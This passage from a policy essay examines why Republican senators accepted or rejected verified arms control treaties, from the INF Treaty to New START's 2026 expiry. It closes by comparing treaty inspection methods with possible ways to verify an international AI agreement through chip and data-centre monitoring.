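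The American exclusion from the protocol did not stop inspectors from looking for secret weapons programmes in countries without nuclear weapons, because those countries did not get the exclusion. Everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, so an inspector who found evidence of them would have discovered nothing new. Other countries wanted fairness. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their commercial secrets while American companies escaped both. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by promising to open American civilian sites too. Linton Brooks, a senior nuclear official, made the same argument in 2004, telling the committee that fewer countries would have accepted the protocol if Washington had not. By March 2004, 81 countries had signed one.

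This answer does not work for the chemical convention. The United States promised to give up its chemical weapons like every other member, so inspectors in America could in principle find a violation. All members also have the same rights, so a government with something to hide could copy the American president's veto or the ban on sending samples abroad. A country that accused the United States of cheating might not trust results from an American laboratory.

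Managed access is easier to defend because it can protect a secret while still letting inspectors check compliance. Under START I, inspectors could count warheads with the covers on. At a pesticide plant, the owner can turn off the screens that show how a process works while inspectors compare stocks and deliveries with the declared figures. The 1998 law similarly closes sales and marketing records but leaves shipment data open. Managed access is less useful when the secret is itself the evidence, as it might be if the suspected violation lay in the design of a new chemical.

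Nobody has tested the strongest American exemptions in a serious dispute. In the convention's first twenty-five years, no member requested a challenge inspection of any country, so no American judge had to decide whether a foreign government's suspicions amounted to probable cause.

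## Did Republicans go on accepting verified treaties after the Cold War?

A narrow majority of Republican senators voted for the chemical weapons convention in 1997. Over the next three decades, Republicans defeated a nuclear test ban, refused a protocol on biological weapons, pulled out of three older treaties and let the last limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons lapse. One explanation is that the party turned against verified treaties in general, but Republican officials say they left the treaties because Russia cheated or China was not bound.

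### The test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Bill Clinton signed it in 1996, but Jesse Helms kept it in the Foreign Relations Committee for two years. In September 1999 a Democrat threatened to hold up other Senate business over the treaty, and Trent Lott, the Republican leader, surprised his opponents by offering a quick vote, which he was confident would defeat it. The committee had held 23 days of hearings on the INF Treaty but held only one on the test ban that October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans supporting it.

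Lott said that thoughtful senators had found the treaty unverifiable and "fundamentally flawed". It provided for 321 monitoring stations worldwide and let members request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event. But critics said the CIA could not tell whether Russia was secretly conducting very small tests in the Arctic. Clinton's officials replied that tests too small to detect would not matter militarily. Paul Nitze had made a similar argument for the INF Treaty.

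Robert Smith of New Hampshire, who had voted against START I, urged the Senate to reject the test ban, arguing that nobody could verify it, that it would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it would put the American arsenal at risk (Congressional Record, 1999). He worried most about the arsenal, because without test explosions scientists would have to rely on a programme of computer simulations and laser experiments to judge whether ageing warheads still worked. The directors of the three weapons laboratories said they were confident in this programme if Congress fully funded it, but they offered no guarantee.

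Inspectors could not have met that objection, because even a perfectly verified ban would have stopped American tests for good. Many of the treaty's opponents did not want to test. They still supported the voluntary moratorium that the United States had observed since 1992, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). But they refused to make a permanent legal promise not to test.

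### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, has no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their main biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new international agency would have visited some of these sites at random and could have investigated suspected violations elsewhere.

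In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the other delegations in Geneva that George W. Bush's administration would not accept the draft even with changes. He said it would do little to catch or deter cheaters and would put American defence and business secrets at risk.

His technical argument was serious. A missile stage is metres long, and a plant that assembles it needs large doors and heavy transport. But a biological weapons programme can use the same fermenters as a vaccine factory, and its staff can clean them before an inspector arrives. The convention also allows governments to keep dangerous germs for protective research, so whether anthrax in a laboratory is a violation depends largely on what the scientists intend to do with it.

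Supporters of the protocol replied that nobody had promised certainty. They argued that declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to hide, and that a government that repeatedly gave poor answers would attract suspicion. They also found it odd that Washington complained the result was weak, since American negotiators had spent years trying to narrow the visits.

The United States had more to expose than most countries because it had a large biodefence programme and a leading drug industry. The chemical industry had campaigned for the chemical weapons convention, but the main American drug industry association opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret biodefence projects. In one, the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see how easily terrorists could do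 the same. In another, the CIA had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but it would have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors.

The refusal is good evidence that some Republicans had turned against inspection, since neither Russian cheating nor China's absence explains it. Both countries belonged to the convention and were taking part in the talks. But the refusal doesn't show that these Republicans opposed every kind of inspection. Mahley said that the traditional approach had worked well for other weapons. The administration's concern for secrets resembled that of the intelligence agencies that had narrowed the INF inspections in 1987. But Reagan's officials redesigned the inspections and kept the treaty, while Bush's officials abandoned the protocol and in December proposed ending the negotiations altogether.

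### A treaty with no inspections of its own

That same December, Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty in six months. He wanted to build defences against small missile attacks by countries such as North Korea, and the treaty forbade them. Verification was not the reason. The Soviets had demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar a decade earlier, and Bush did not accuse Russia of a new violation.

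Bush also planned deep cuts in American nuclear forces, preferably without a treaty. Russia wanted a binding agreement, as did Joe Biden, then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who insisted that significant obligations on warheads required the Senate's consent (Bergstrom 2014, in *Rubio vs Gottemoeller*). Helms joined him in a letter to the secretary of state, which shows that some opponents of arms control firmly defended the Senate's role in it.

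The result was the Moscow Treaty, a document of fewer than 500 words that Bush and Vladimir Putin signed in May 2002. Each country would have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired. The treaty did not define a warhead or require anyone to destroy one, so both sides could put the surplus in storage. Either could leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. Bergstrom describes the administration's aim as "minimizing constraints and maintaining flexibility".

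The Moscow Treaty contained no inspections. START I inspectors could keep working until that treaty expired in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's only deadline. Their inspections also could not directly confirm compliance with the new limit, because it counted warheads actually deployed, while START I used assigned warhead numbers.

The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty in March 2003 by 95 votes to 0. This time Democrats complained about verification, and the Senate defeated an amendment by John Kerry on monitoring Russian compliance. Officials argued that Bush would have made the cuts whatever Russia did, so the United States would be no worse off than planned if Russia cheated.

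That argument is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans always insisted on verification. They had called SALT II and the test ban unverifiable, then accepted the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions. The treaty required the United States to do only what its president already intended, and he remained free to change his mind. Republicans seem to have demanded proof of compliance mainly when a treaty would restrict something they wanted America to be able to do.

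### New START

When START I expired in December 2009, American inspectors lost access to Russian missile bases. Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START the following April. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, and ended permanent monitoring at Votkinsk.

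Republican senators had three main objections, according to Michael Krepon in an essay for the Stimson Center:

- **Verification.** Christopher Bond of Missouri, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, argued that ten warhead inspections a year would cover only 2 or 3 percent of Russia's missiles.
- **Missile defence.** The preamble mentioned a link between offensive and defensive weapons, which critics feared Moscow would use to oppose American defences.
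- **Modernisation.** Jon Kyl of Arizona, who led the Republicans on the issue, wanted more money for nuclear laboratories and weapons.

Obama tried to meet the third objection by promising about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, a clear case of the "ratification premium" that Kreps and colleagues describe. Kyl still voted no, but the promise helped win over other Republicans.

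Krepon called all three objections "flimsy". He argued that without the treaty there would be less verification, less political support for missile defence and less money for the laboratories. He was clearly right about verification, since the treaty provided for 18 inspections a year and without it there would be none.

During the debate, Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma proposed tripling the number of inspections, and most Republicans voted for it. Inspections were reciprocal, so the amendment would also have tripled Russian visits to American bases. Some senators probably liked it because any change to the text would have sent the treaty back to Moscow, an outcome opponents of the INF Treaty had hoped for in 1988. Still, few people who objected to foreign inspectors on principle would have tried to block a treaty by voting for more inspections.

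Obama waited until after the November elections for the vote, which gave a few moderate Republicans political cover, according to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control*. The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted yes, a third of those who voted. One was Richard Lugar, who had opposed the test ban. But Orrin Hatch of Utah and John McCain of Arizona, who had voted for the INF Treaty and START I, voted no.

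Two thirds of the Republicans voted no, against the advice of many of the party's elders. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to George H. W. Bush, called the fight "baffling", and Krepon counted only one of Reagan's leading national security advisers against the treaty. China played little part in the debate, and opponents' doubts about Russia's record were not enough to explain the vote. The change since 1992 probably did not come from new objections to Russians inspecting American missiles.

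### Leaving the INF Treaty

The 2019 withdrawal from the INF Treaty fits the Republican officials' explanation much better. In 2014 the Obama administration declared that Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile, and NATO later accepted the finding. Obama stayed in the treaty and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and it had done so by August 2019.

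The treaty's inspections could not help detect the violation, because the right to carry them out had ended in 2001. American intelligence had to detect it without them, as Brigadier General Lajoie had expected. In January 2019 Russia showed a missile canister to foreign officials, but the United States dismissed the display because a missile's range cannot be determined by looking at its container.

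The other reason was China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time of the announcement, had argued as early as 2011 that the United States should leave unless other countries accepted the same limits. So Russian cheating may have been the occasion for a withdrawal that part of the administration already wanted.

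Trump's main argument against the INF Treaty was that Russia was breaking it. He did invoke sovereignty that year against the Arms Trade Treaty, a United Nations agreement on weapons exports. When he withdrew the American signature from it, he promised to "never surrender American sovereignty to anyone" and warned of foreign bureaucrats threatening gun rights.

### The end of New START

Trump's first administration tried and failed to bring China into nuclear talks, and left New START's future unsettled. Biden extended the treaty for five years in 2021, the only extension it allowed. The United States and Russia had already suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. New START expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

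Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep to the limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). In January Trump said, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). Putin's offer did not include inspections, so a Republican who cared about verification had a legitimate reason to be unimpressed.

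No binding agreement has replaced the treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Without inspections or data exchanges, each government has to rely on its own intelligence to check whether the other is staying within those limits.

The administration set out its terms the day after the treaty expired. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control could no longer involve only the United States and Russia, that Washington would not ignore violations to get an agreement, and that it would negotiate from strength (Rubio, in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*). In Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, complained that New START had covered no Chinese weapons and none of Russia's thousands of short-range ones. He quoted Fred Iklé's 1961 warning about unpunished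 violations. But he acknowledged that New START's inspections and data exchanges had been useful, and asked for new arrangements that were "verifiable, enforceable" (DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

China immediately refused to take part. Its ambassador said the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. Trump was less strict than his officials and told an interviewer in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese.

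### Talks about talks

The second Trump administration has since pursued talks with China more actively. In October 2026 CNN reported that American officials had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites with China, and that Beijing had suggested visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that suggestion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That same week the American mission to the United Nations called the test ban "an unverifiable treaty". If CNN was right, the administration was criticizing a multilateral treaty's verification while considering letting Chinese visitors into an American nuclear test site.

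On 19 November Trump met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen. Their declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and mentioned no limits. It also stressed "the principle of state consent" and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). A sovereigntist could be comfortable with both parts, since the three governments were agreeing to talk to one another and rejecting an independent court.

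Trump said China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing for me to do". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat his government's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But the next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the conditions for formal disarmament talks did not yet exist, either between Russia and the United States or with China included (Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, blames Trump for much of the delay. He writes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump has "squandered numerous opportunities" for such talks.

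### Verification, cheating or China?

Russian cheating and China's freedom from limits explain most of the case against the INF Treaty and the refusal to keep New START's limits. Russian restrictions were also the main complaint about Open Skies. These reasons do not explain the earlier decisions: the test ban vote, the rejection of the biological protocol, the ABM withdrawal and the 26 votes against New START.

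Republicans did not clearly turn against verification itself. They supported the Additional Protocol in 2004, though only with a right to turn inspectors away, and voted for more inspections in 2010. Their willingness to accept lasting limits on American tests, missile defences and missiles declined more clearly. Inspection could reassure them that the other side was complying with a treaty, but not that the treaty's limits were worth accepting.

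The demand that China join is harder to judge. China is building up its forces, and a treaty with Russia alone would leave them unlimited. But an administration that wanted no limits could safely make the same demand as long as Beijing kept refusing. Conservatives faced the same suspicion in the 1980s when they asked for inspectors whom Moscow would not admit. Gorbachev tested their sincerity by agreeing to inspections, but Trump's demand hasn't been tested because Xi has so far not agreed to join.

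## What best explains acceptance: the threat, the verification or the president?

About nine in ten Republican senators voted for the INF Treaty and START I. Only a third voted for New START, although it was also a treaty with Moscow that let each country inspect the other's missile bases. At least five explanations could account for the earlier support, and each leads to a different prediction about other treaties:

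- Conservatives feared the Soviet Union and wanted Americans inside its missile plants. If so, they should have been keenest on inspection treaties when Moscow looked most dangerous.
- The inspections were well designed and gave Americans useful access without exposing too many secrets. If so, Republicans should prefer treaties with inspections to treaties without them.
- Conservatives trusted Reagan and Bush on defence. If so, support should depend on which president signed the treaty.
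- The parties were less polarised. If so, Republican support should have fallen steadily as the parties moved apart, whoever was president.
- Sovereigntism never applied to reciprocal bargains between governments. If so, Republicans should accept a rival government's inspectors more readily than an international agency's.

### Comparing the votes

Kreps and colleagues published a table of Senate votes on arms control treaties that lists the president's party and the support from each party, but it gives the wrong year for four votes. The Senate approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1969, not 1970, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, in November 1991, not 1992. It approved START I in October 1992, not 1994, and the Moscow Treaty in March 2003, not 2002. The START I error matters most because a 1994 date would place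 the vote under Clinton rather than Bush.

The table below uses the corrected dates and adds inspections and three agreements missing from the original: Open Skies, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Foreign inspections of American sites | President who signed | President at the vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1963, 80–19 | None | Kennedy (D) | Kennedy (D) | 76% |
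| Outer Space Treaty | 1967, 88–0 | None | Johnson (D) | Johnson (D) | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1969, 83–15 | None required | Johnson (D) | Nixon (R) | 80% |
| ABM Treaty | 1972, 88–2 | None | Nixon (R) | Nixon (R) | 98% |
| SALT II | No vote | None | Carter (D) | – | – |
| INF Treaty | 1988, 93–5 | Yes | Reagan (R) | Reagan (R) | 91% |
| Threshold Test Ban | 1990, 98–0 | At the nuclear test site | Nixon (R) | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 100% |
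| CFE | 1991, 90–4 | At bases in Europe | G. H. W. Bush (R) | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 90% |
| START I | 1992, 93–6 | Yes | G. H. W. Bush (R) | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 88% |
| Open Skies | 1993, unanimous | Observation flights | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Clinton (D) | 100% |
| START II | 1996, 87–4 | Yes | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Clinton (D) | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997, 74–26 | By an international agency | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Clinton (D) | 53% |
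| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1999, 48–51 | By an international agency, on request | Clinton (D) | Clinton (D) | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003, 95–0 | None of its own | G. W. Bush (R) | G. W. Bush (R) | 100% |
| Additional Protocol | 2004, "overwhelming" | By an international agency, with a right to refuse | Clinton (D) | G. W. Bush (R) | No party figures |
| New START | 2010, 71–26 | Yes | Obama (D) | Obama (D) | 33% |

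Whether a treaty allowed inspections of American sites is a weak predictor of how Republicans voted. Every treaty without such inspections that reached a vote won at least 76 percent of Republicans, while support for treaties with them ranged from 7 to 100 percent. But negotiators added inspections to treaties that would otherwise have been hard to trust, so the table cannot show that the INF Treaty would have passed without them. After the fight over SALT II, it probably would have failed without inspections.

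Fear of Moscow does not explain acceptance any better. Republican support for missile cuts was about the same in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, as it had been in 1988, and it was unanimous in 2003, when relations with Russia were good. A dangerous rival gives senators more reason to want inspectors but less reason to trust the treaty, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

As the parties polarised, Republican support collapsed only for arms treaties that Democratic presidents both signed and brought to a vote. Republicans gave the two such treaties of the 1960s 76 and 100 percent support, but they gave the test ban 7 percent in 1999 and New START 33 percent in 2010. They still gave START II 91 percent in 1996 and the Moscow Treaty 100 percent in 2003, although the parties were further apart by then than in 1988. Two low votes are not much evidence, though, and many Republicans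 would have disliked a permanent ban on testing from any president. The Additional Protocol, which the United States signed under Clinton, passed easily after George W. Bush sent it to the Senate.

Three treaties that George H. W. Bush signed and Clinton had to get through the Senate offer the best test of the view that sovereigntism never applied to bargains between governments. Open Skies passed unanimously, and START II won the votes of 91 percent of Republicans. The Chemical Weapons Convention won only 53 percent of them just fifteen months after START II. It was the only one of the three with an international agency that chose which sites to inspect. But it also applied to private companies, so the agency may not fully explain the drop in support.

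Of the factors in the table, a Republican president's signature most reliably goes with high Republican support, perhaps partly because Republican presidents sign treaties that Republicans like. The Moscow Treaty, for example, required only what George W. Bush already planned to do.

### Why a hawk's signature might reassure

In December 1971 Mike Mansfield, a Democratic senator, said of Richard Nixon's opening to China that "perhaps only a Nixon" could have got away with it. The Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China* calls this a myth, because other American politicians also favoured engagement and some received invitations to China before Nixon did. But their willingness to go does not prove that voters would have forgiven them. Mao Zedong seems to have shared Mansfield's view, telling Nixon that he preferred rightists because "those on the right can do what those on the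 left talk about".

Kreps and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical model of how the Senate approves treaties. Each politician judges a situation by this formula:

utility = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and *f* is the same share for the rival. The first part, 1 − m, is what remains for everything else. The fraction m / (m + f) is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, such as influence or territory. *g* measures how much the politician cares about that competition, so a hawk has a higher *g* than a dove.

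Suppose that the country spends 0.21 and its rival 0.09, and that a treaty would cut these to 0.16 and 0.04. The president knows from secret intelligence whether the rival will comply, but most senators do not. The results for a hawk and a dove are:

| Situation | m | f | Hawk (g = 1) | Dove (g = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.49 | 1.24 |
| Treaty, rival complies | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.64 | 1.35 |
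| Treaty, rival cheats | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.48 | 1.25 |

Without a treaty, for instance, the hawk gets 0.79 from civilian spending plus 0.21/0.30, or 0.70, from the competition. If the rival complies with a treaty, both presidents gain considerably. If the rival cheats, the hawk ends up slightly worse off than without a treaty and would not sign, while the dove ends up slightly better off and would sign anyway.

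The dove is acting rationally. In the appendix by Kreps and colleagues, each politician's ideal level of military spending is √(g × f) − f. Against a rival spending 0.09, the ideal is 0.21 for the hawk but only 0.15 for the dove, who therefore wants to cut spending whatever the rival does. Senators can infer from a hawk's signature that the rival will comply, but they can infer nothing about compliance from a dove's.

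A dovish president can still win ratification if a senator who knows the secret intelligence endorses the treaty. Such experts are often hawks and may belong to the other party, so they may want something in return. Suppose an expert with the hawk's preferences would gain 0.20 from denying the president a victory. If the rival will comply, the treaty is worth 0.15 more to this senator than no treaty, so a concession worth 0.05 is enough to win an endorsement. If the rival will cheat, the concession must be worth 0.21. Other senators can see how much the president conceded, and a small concession is a sign that the treaty is safe. The concession, known as the ratification premium, is usually more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover. Carter offered one for SALT II, and Obama made one for New START.

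Hawks also make concessions, but they give up less. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972, Nixon agreed to spend money on the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, which his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". The hawkish Democrat Henry Jackson settled for a demand that the next agreement set equal limits. In 2010, by contrast, Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator, which is the inference about doves that the model predicts.

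### Where the model fits badly

The INF Treaty is not one of the four cases Kreps and colleagues examined in detail, and their model fits it only in part. Under the model, a hawk's signature should have been enough to reassure the Senate. Reagan's reputation probably helped, but his administration still needed months of testimony and outside endorsements. Conservative activists accused him of appeasement, and some critics evidently thought he had stopped being a hawk. The model doesn't allow for that possibility, because in it a president's preferences are fixed and known.

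The model also cannot separate distrust from partisanship. In the model, a senator who dislikes giving the other party a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such bias. The Republicans who voted against New START may have doubted Obama's judgement, wanted him to fail, or both, so the trust and polarisation explanations overlap. As the parties move apart, Democratic presidents have to offer more to win an endorsement, and some will decide the treaty isn't worth it.

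*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith 2022) models a foreign government that offers a deal before an election and may have to renegotiate it with the winner. A hawk can threaten to walk away more credibly than a dove, which should help the hawk get better terms. But if people vote for the leader they expect to get the best terms after the election, a hawk may reject a deal that would benefit both countries, or even accept a worse one than a dove would. The theory concerns elections and not the Senate, so it does not contradict Kreps and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that hawks always negotiate better treaties.

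### Reagan also needed Gorbachev

Reagan was at least as hawkish in 1983 as in 1987, but in 1983 he had no treaty. The biggest change between those years was on the Soviet side. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that the usual story about hawks making peace leaves out Mikhail Gorbachev, who was plainly a dove.

His explanation depends on elections. American presidents have to persuade the public, which trusts a hawk who says the time is right for peace. Gorbachev did not face voters in the same way, so he could act on his wish for cooperation. He removed the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and surrounded himself with people who shared his aims. Reagan valued Gorbachev as a partner for his willingness to compromise, and Gorbachev valued Reagan because a deal with him would last. Nixon made that point to Gorbachev in person in July 1986 and urged him not to wait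 for a softer president.

Gorbachev also made Reagan's task at home easier. When he came to Washington to sign the INF Treaty, twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably, and 60 percent thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders.

Goldfien tests the theory on the end of the Cold War and on the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. Both cases paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove and ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often other pairings succeed or how often this one fails. But the theory explains why conservatives got the chance to vote on inspectors at all. American politics alone cannot explain that, because Moscow had refused to admit inspectors until the mid-1980s.

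### What experiments show about hawks and doves

History offers few cases, and leaders choose when to seek peace, so researchers have also tested the idea on the public. In April and May 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 American citizens about an imaginary president in 2027. They randomly described him as a hawk or a dove and as a Republican or a Democrat. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there to improve relations with China, while the rest read that he had left things as they were.

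The peace gesture raised disapproval whoever made it, by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. When respondents learned that China had responded well, they rewarded the hawk and still penalised the dove. They were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, and the gesture made the hawk seem more moderate.

Two further experiments, in April and May 2021, reversed the roles. A Russian leader offered to close military bases in the Arctic, and American adults decided whether the United States should close some too. In the experiment where the United States was the stronger power in the region, with 2,186 people, about 30 percent wanted to respond in kind after a Russian hawk closed a single base, and the figure was 16 points higher for a Russian dove. In the experiment where Russia was stronger, with 2,389 people, only about 17 percent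 wanted to respond to the hawk's small gesture, and the figure for the dove was not significantly higher. More people wanted to respond when Russia closed most of its bases.

Together these results suggest that a hawkish American president and a dovish foreign leader are a promising combination, as in 1987. The results are weaker evidence about the Senate. None of the experiments mentioned inspections or a treaty, and most voters pay little attention to arms control. In a December 2010 poll that Kreps and colleagues cite, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, shortly before the Senate voted on it.

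It is also unclear how far the result applies to real presidents. In 2018, when Donald Trump was preparing to meet the North Korean leader, Mattes and Weeks thought Trump's reputation as a hawk might help him at home. In *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) replied that American politics had become more complicated since Nixon's trip.

### Twenty-four decisions

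One study used qualitative comparative analysis to examine 24 American decisions about arms control treaties, from the Limited Test Ban in 1963 to the extension of New START in 2021. In this method, researchers give each decision a yes or no on several conditions, then look for combinations that consistently go with the same result. The result here was whether the United States supported a treaty, as it did 15 times, or rejected, refused to join or left one, as it did nine times.

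There were four conditions:

- The president was a Republican.
- Conservative Republicans were strong in the Senate, judged by their number and their voting records. The dividing line was their strength in 1995, just after a large Republican election victory.
- The treaty lacked reciprocity, because its terms were unequal, a major power stayed outside it, or both American parties agreed that someone was breaking it.
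- The decision came after the Cold War.

Two combinations led to rejection or withdrawal. One was a Democratic president with a treaty that lacked reciprocity, as with the test ban in 1999. The other was a Republican president with strong conservatives in the Senate, as when Trump left the INF Treaty and Open Skies. Two other combinations led to support. One was a Democratic president with a reciprocal treaty. The other was a Republican president during the Cold War with weaker conservatives in the Senate, as when the Senate originally approved the INF Treaty.

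These patterns covered 21 of the 24 decisions. The exceptions were START I, the Moscow Treaty and the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. All three had the same answers on the four conditions, but the United States supported the first two treaties and withdrew from the third.

The results count against the simplest form of the "Nixon to China" argument. Republican presidents have made treaties easier to approve, but only Republican presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties in force. A Republican president's allies in the Senate seem to influence whether he uses his credibility to make an agreement or to leave one.

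The study has serious limits as evidence about inspectors. It does not include verification as a condition, so it cannot show whether inspections made any difference. It explains the country's decisions rather than the votes of individual Republicans. Some combinations of conditions never occurred, and others occurred in only two or three cases. The coding also takes judgement. SALT II, for example, counts as lacking reciprocity because of Soviet conduct, although its limits were equal on paper. The list of cases leaves out decisions to stay in a treaty, such as Obama's decision to stay in the INF Treaty when he found that Russia was violating it.

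The author also compared 33 recorded Senate votes on security treaties between 1948 and 2020. Senators voted against them significantly more often under Democratic presidents, which agrees with the table above.

### Are the treaties a counterexample to sovereigntism?

The president's identity helps explain why Republicans voted yes, but not why so few of them complained about sovereignty. The claim that these treaties are a counterexample depends on that lack of complaint. The treaties show that sovereigntists can accept a real loss only if the inspections took away something they valued, conservatives noticed the loss, and people who resisted outside authority elsewhere accepted it anyway.

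The INF Treaty, START I and Open Skies mostly fail this test. Inspectors' immunity from American courts was a real but small concession. The critics of 1988 and 1992 talked about cheating, missiles and Europe, and the officials who wanted to keep Soviet inspectors out were protecting secrets.

Orrin Hatch of Utah comes closest to being a conservative who weighed a loss of sovereignty and accepted it. He was one of the senators behind the sovereignty conditions that the Senate attached to the Genocide Convention in 1986, and he voted for both missile treaties even though they allowed foreign inspectors to live in his state. But in 1987 he complained that verification would be too weak, so he seems to have wanted more inspection rather than to have accepted it despite concerns about sovereignty.

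A sovereigntist can go further and argue that Soviet inspections involved no loss of sovereignty to weigh. John Fonte objects to bodies that can overrule Americans, and Soviet inspectors could not overrule anyone. The Senate had consented to their visits, which were reciprocal, and Washington could withdraw from the treaty. On this view, a senator who voted for the INF Treaty and against the chemical convention was applying the same principle both times. This argument fits well with the fall in Republican support from START II to the chemical convention. It also fits well with the timing of conservatives' open talk about sovereignty, which began when an international agency was going to send the inspectors.

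A weakness of this reply is that hardly anyone in 1988 defended Soviet inspectors by arguing that the treaty was a bargain between two governments, so later writers may have supplied the principle. The principle would also be empty if sovereigntists could accept any agreement and then declare that it had never touched sovereignty, so they need to say in advance what would touch it. The obvious candidate is an agency that chooses for itself which American sites to inspect, since Fonte, John Yoo and others have objected to bodies of roughly this kind.

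By that standard, the chemical convention is a better counterexample than any of the three treaties Reagan and Bush signed with Moscow. Conservatives argued publicly for months about how much it would weaken American sovereignty, and then 29 of 55 Republican senators voted for it. They did so only after adding warrant requirements and other protections, and some were moderates who had never objected to international institutions. But Trent Lott, who negotiated many of the conditions and voted yes, was not an obvious moderate, and two years later he led the defeat of the test ban.

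Cold War inspections are therefore good evidence that conservatives will let a rival's inspectors into sites Americans have chosen, but poor evidence that they will give up anything sovereigntists care about. The Chemical Weapons Convention is some evidence that they will, although the protections that won Republican votes also reduced what the United States gave up.

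## Which parts of arms control inspection could an AI agreement copy?

An AI agreement could copy the basic arrangement of the missile treaties, in which each government lists its own sites and admits the other's inspectors to them. Inspectors could already count the chips in a listed data centre, but they could not yet reliably find out what the chips had computed without seeing secrets that companies and intelligence agencies would fight to protect.

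No AI agreement with inspections like those in arms control exists. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these steps include no verification or enforcement.

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on chips. Developers train a leading AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for months, which produces a file of numbers called weights. The chips are physical, and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under export control.

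The main features of arms control inspection all have possible AI counterparts:

| Arms control feature | AI counterpart and what it would show | Secrets at risk | Does the technology exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | A list of large data centres, showing where chips should be | Which sites do military or intelligence work | Yes |
| Data exchange and counts | Serial numbers that inspectors compare with the racks | The size and layout of a company's computing | Yes |
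| Portal monitoring | Tracking of new chips from the factory, showing how many exist | Production figures and customers | Mostly |
| National technical means | Satellite images and power records, showing large undeclared sites | Few, since no visitor enters | Only for large sites |
| Managed access | Confidential checks on what the chips computed | Model weights, customer data, training methods | Designs and early pilots |
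| Inspection quotas | A yearly cap on visits or on checks of records | More with each check | Yes for visits |
| Compliance report | The president's yearly verdict to Congress | Intelligence sources | Needs only a law |

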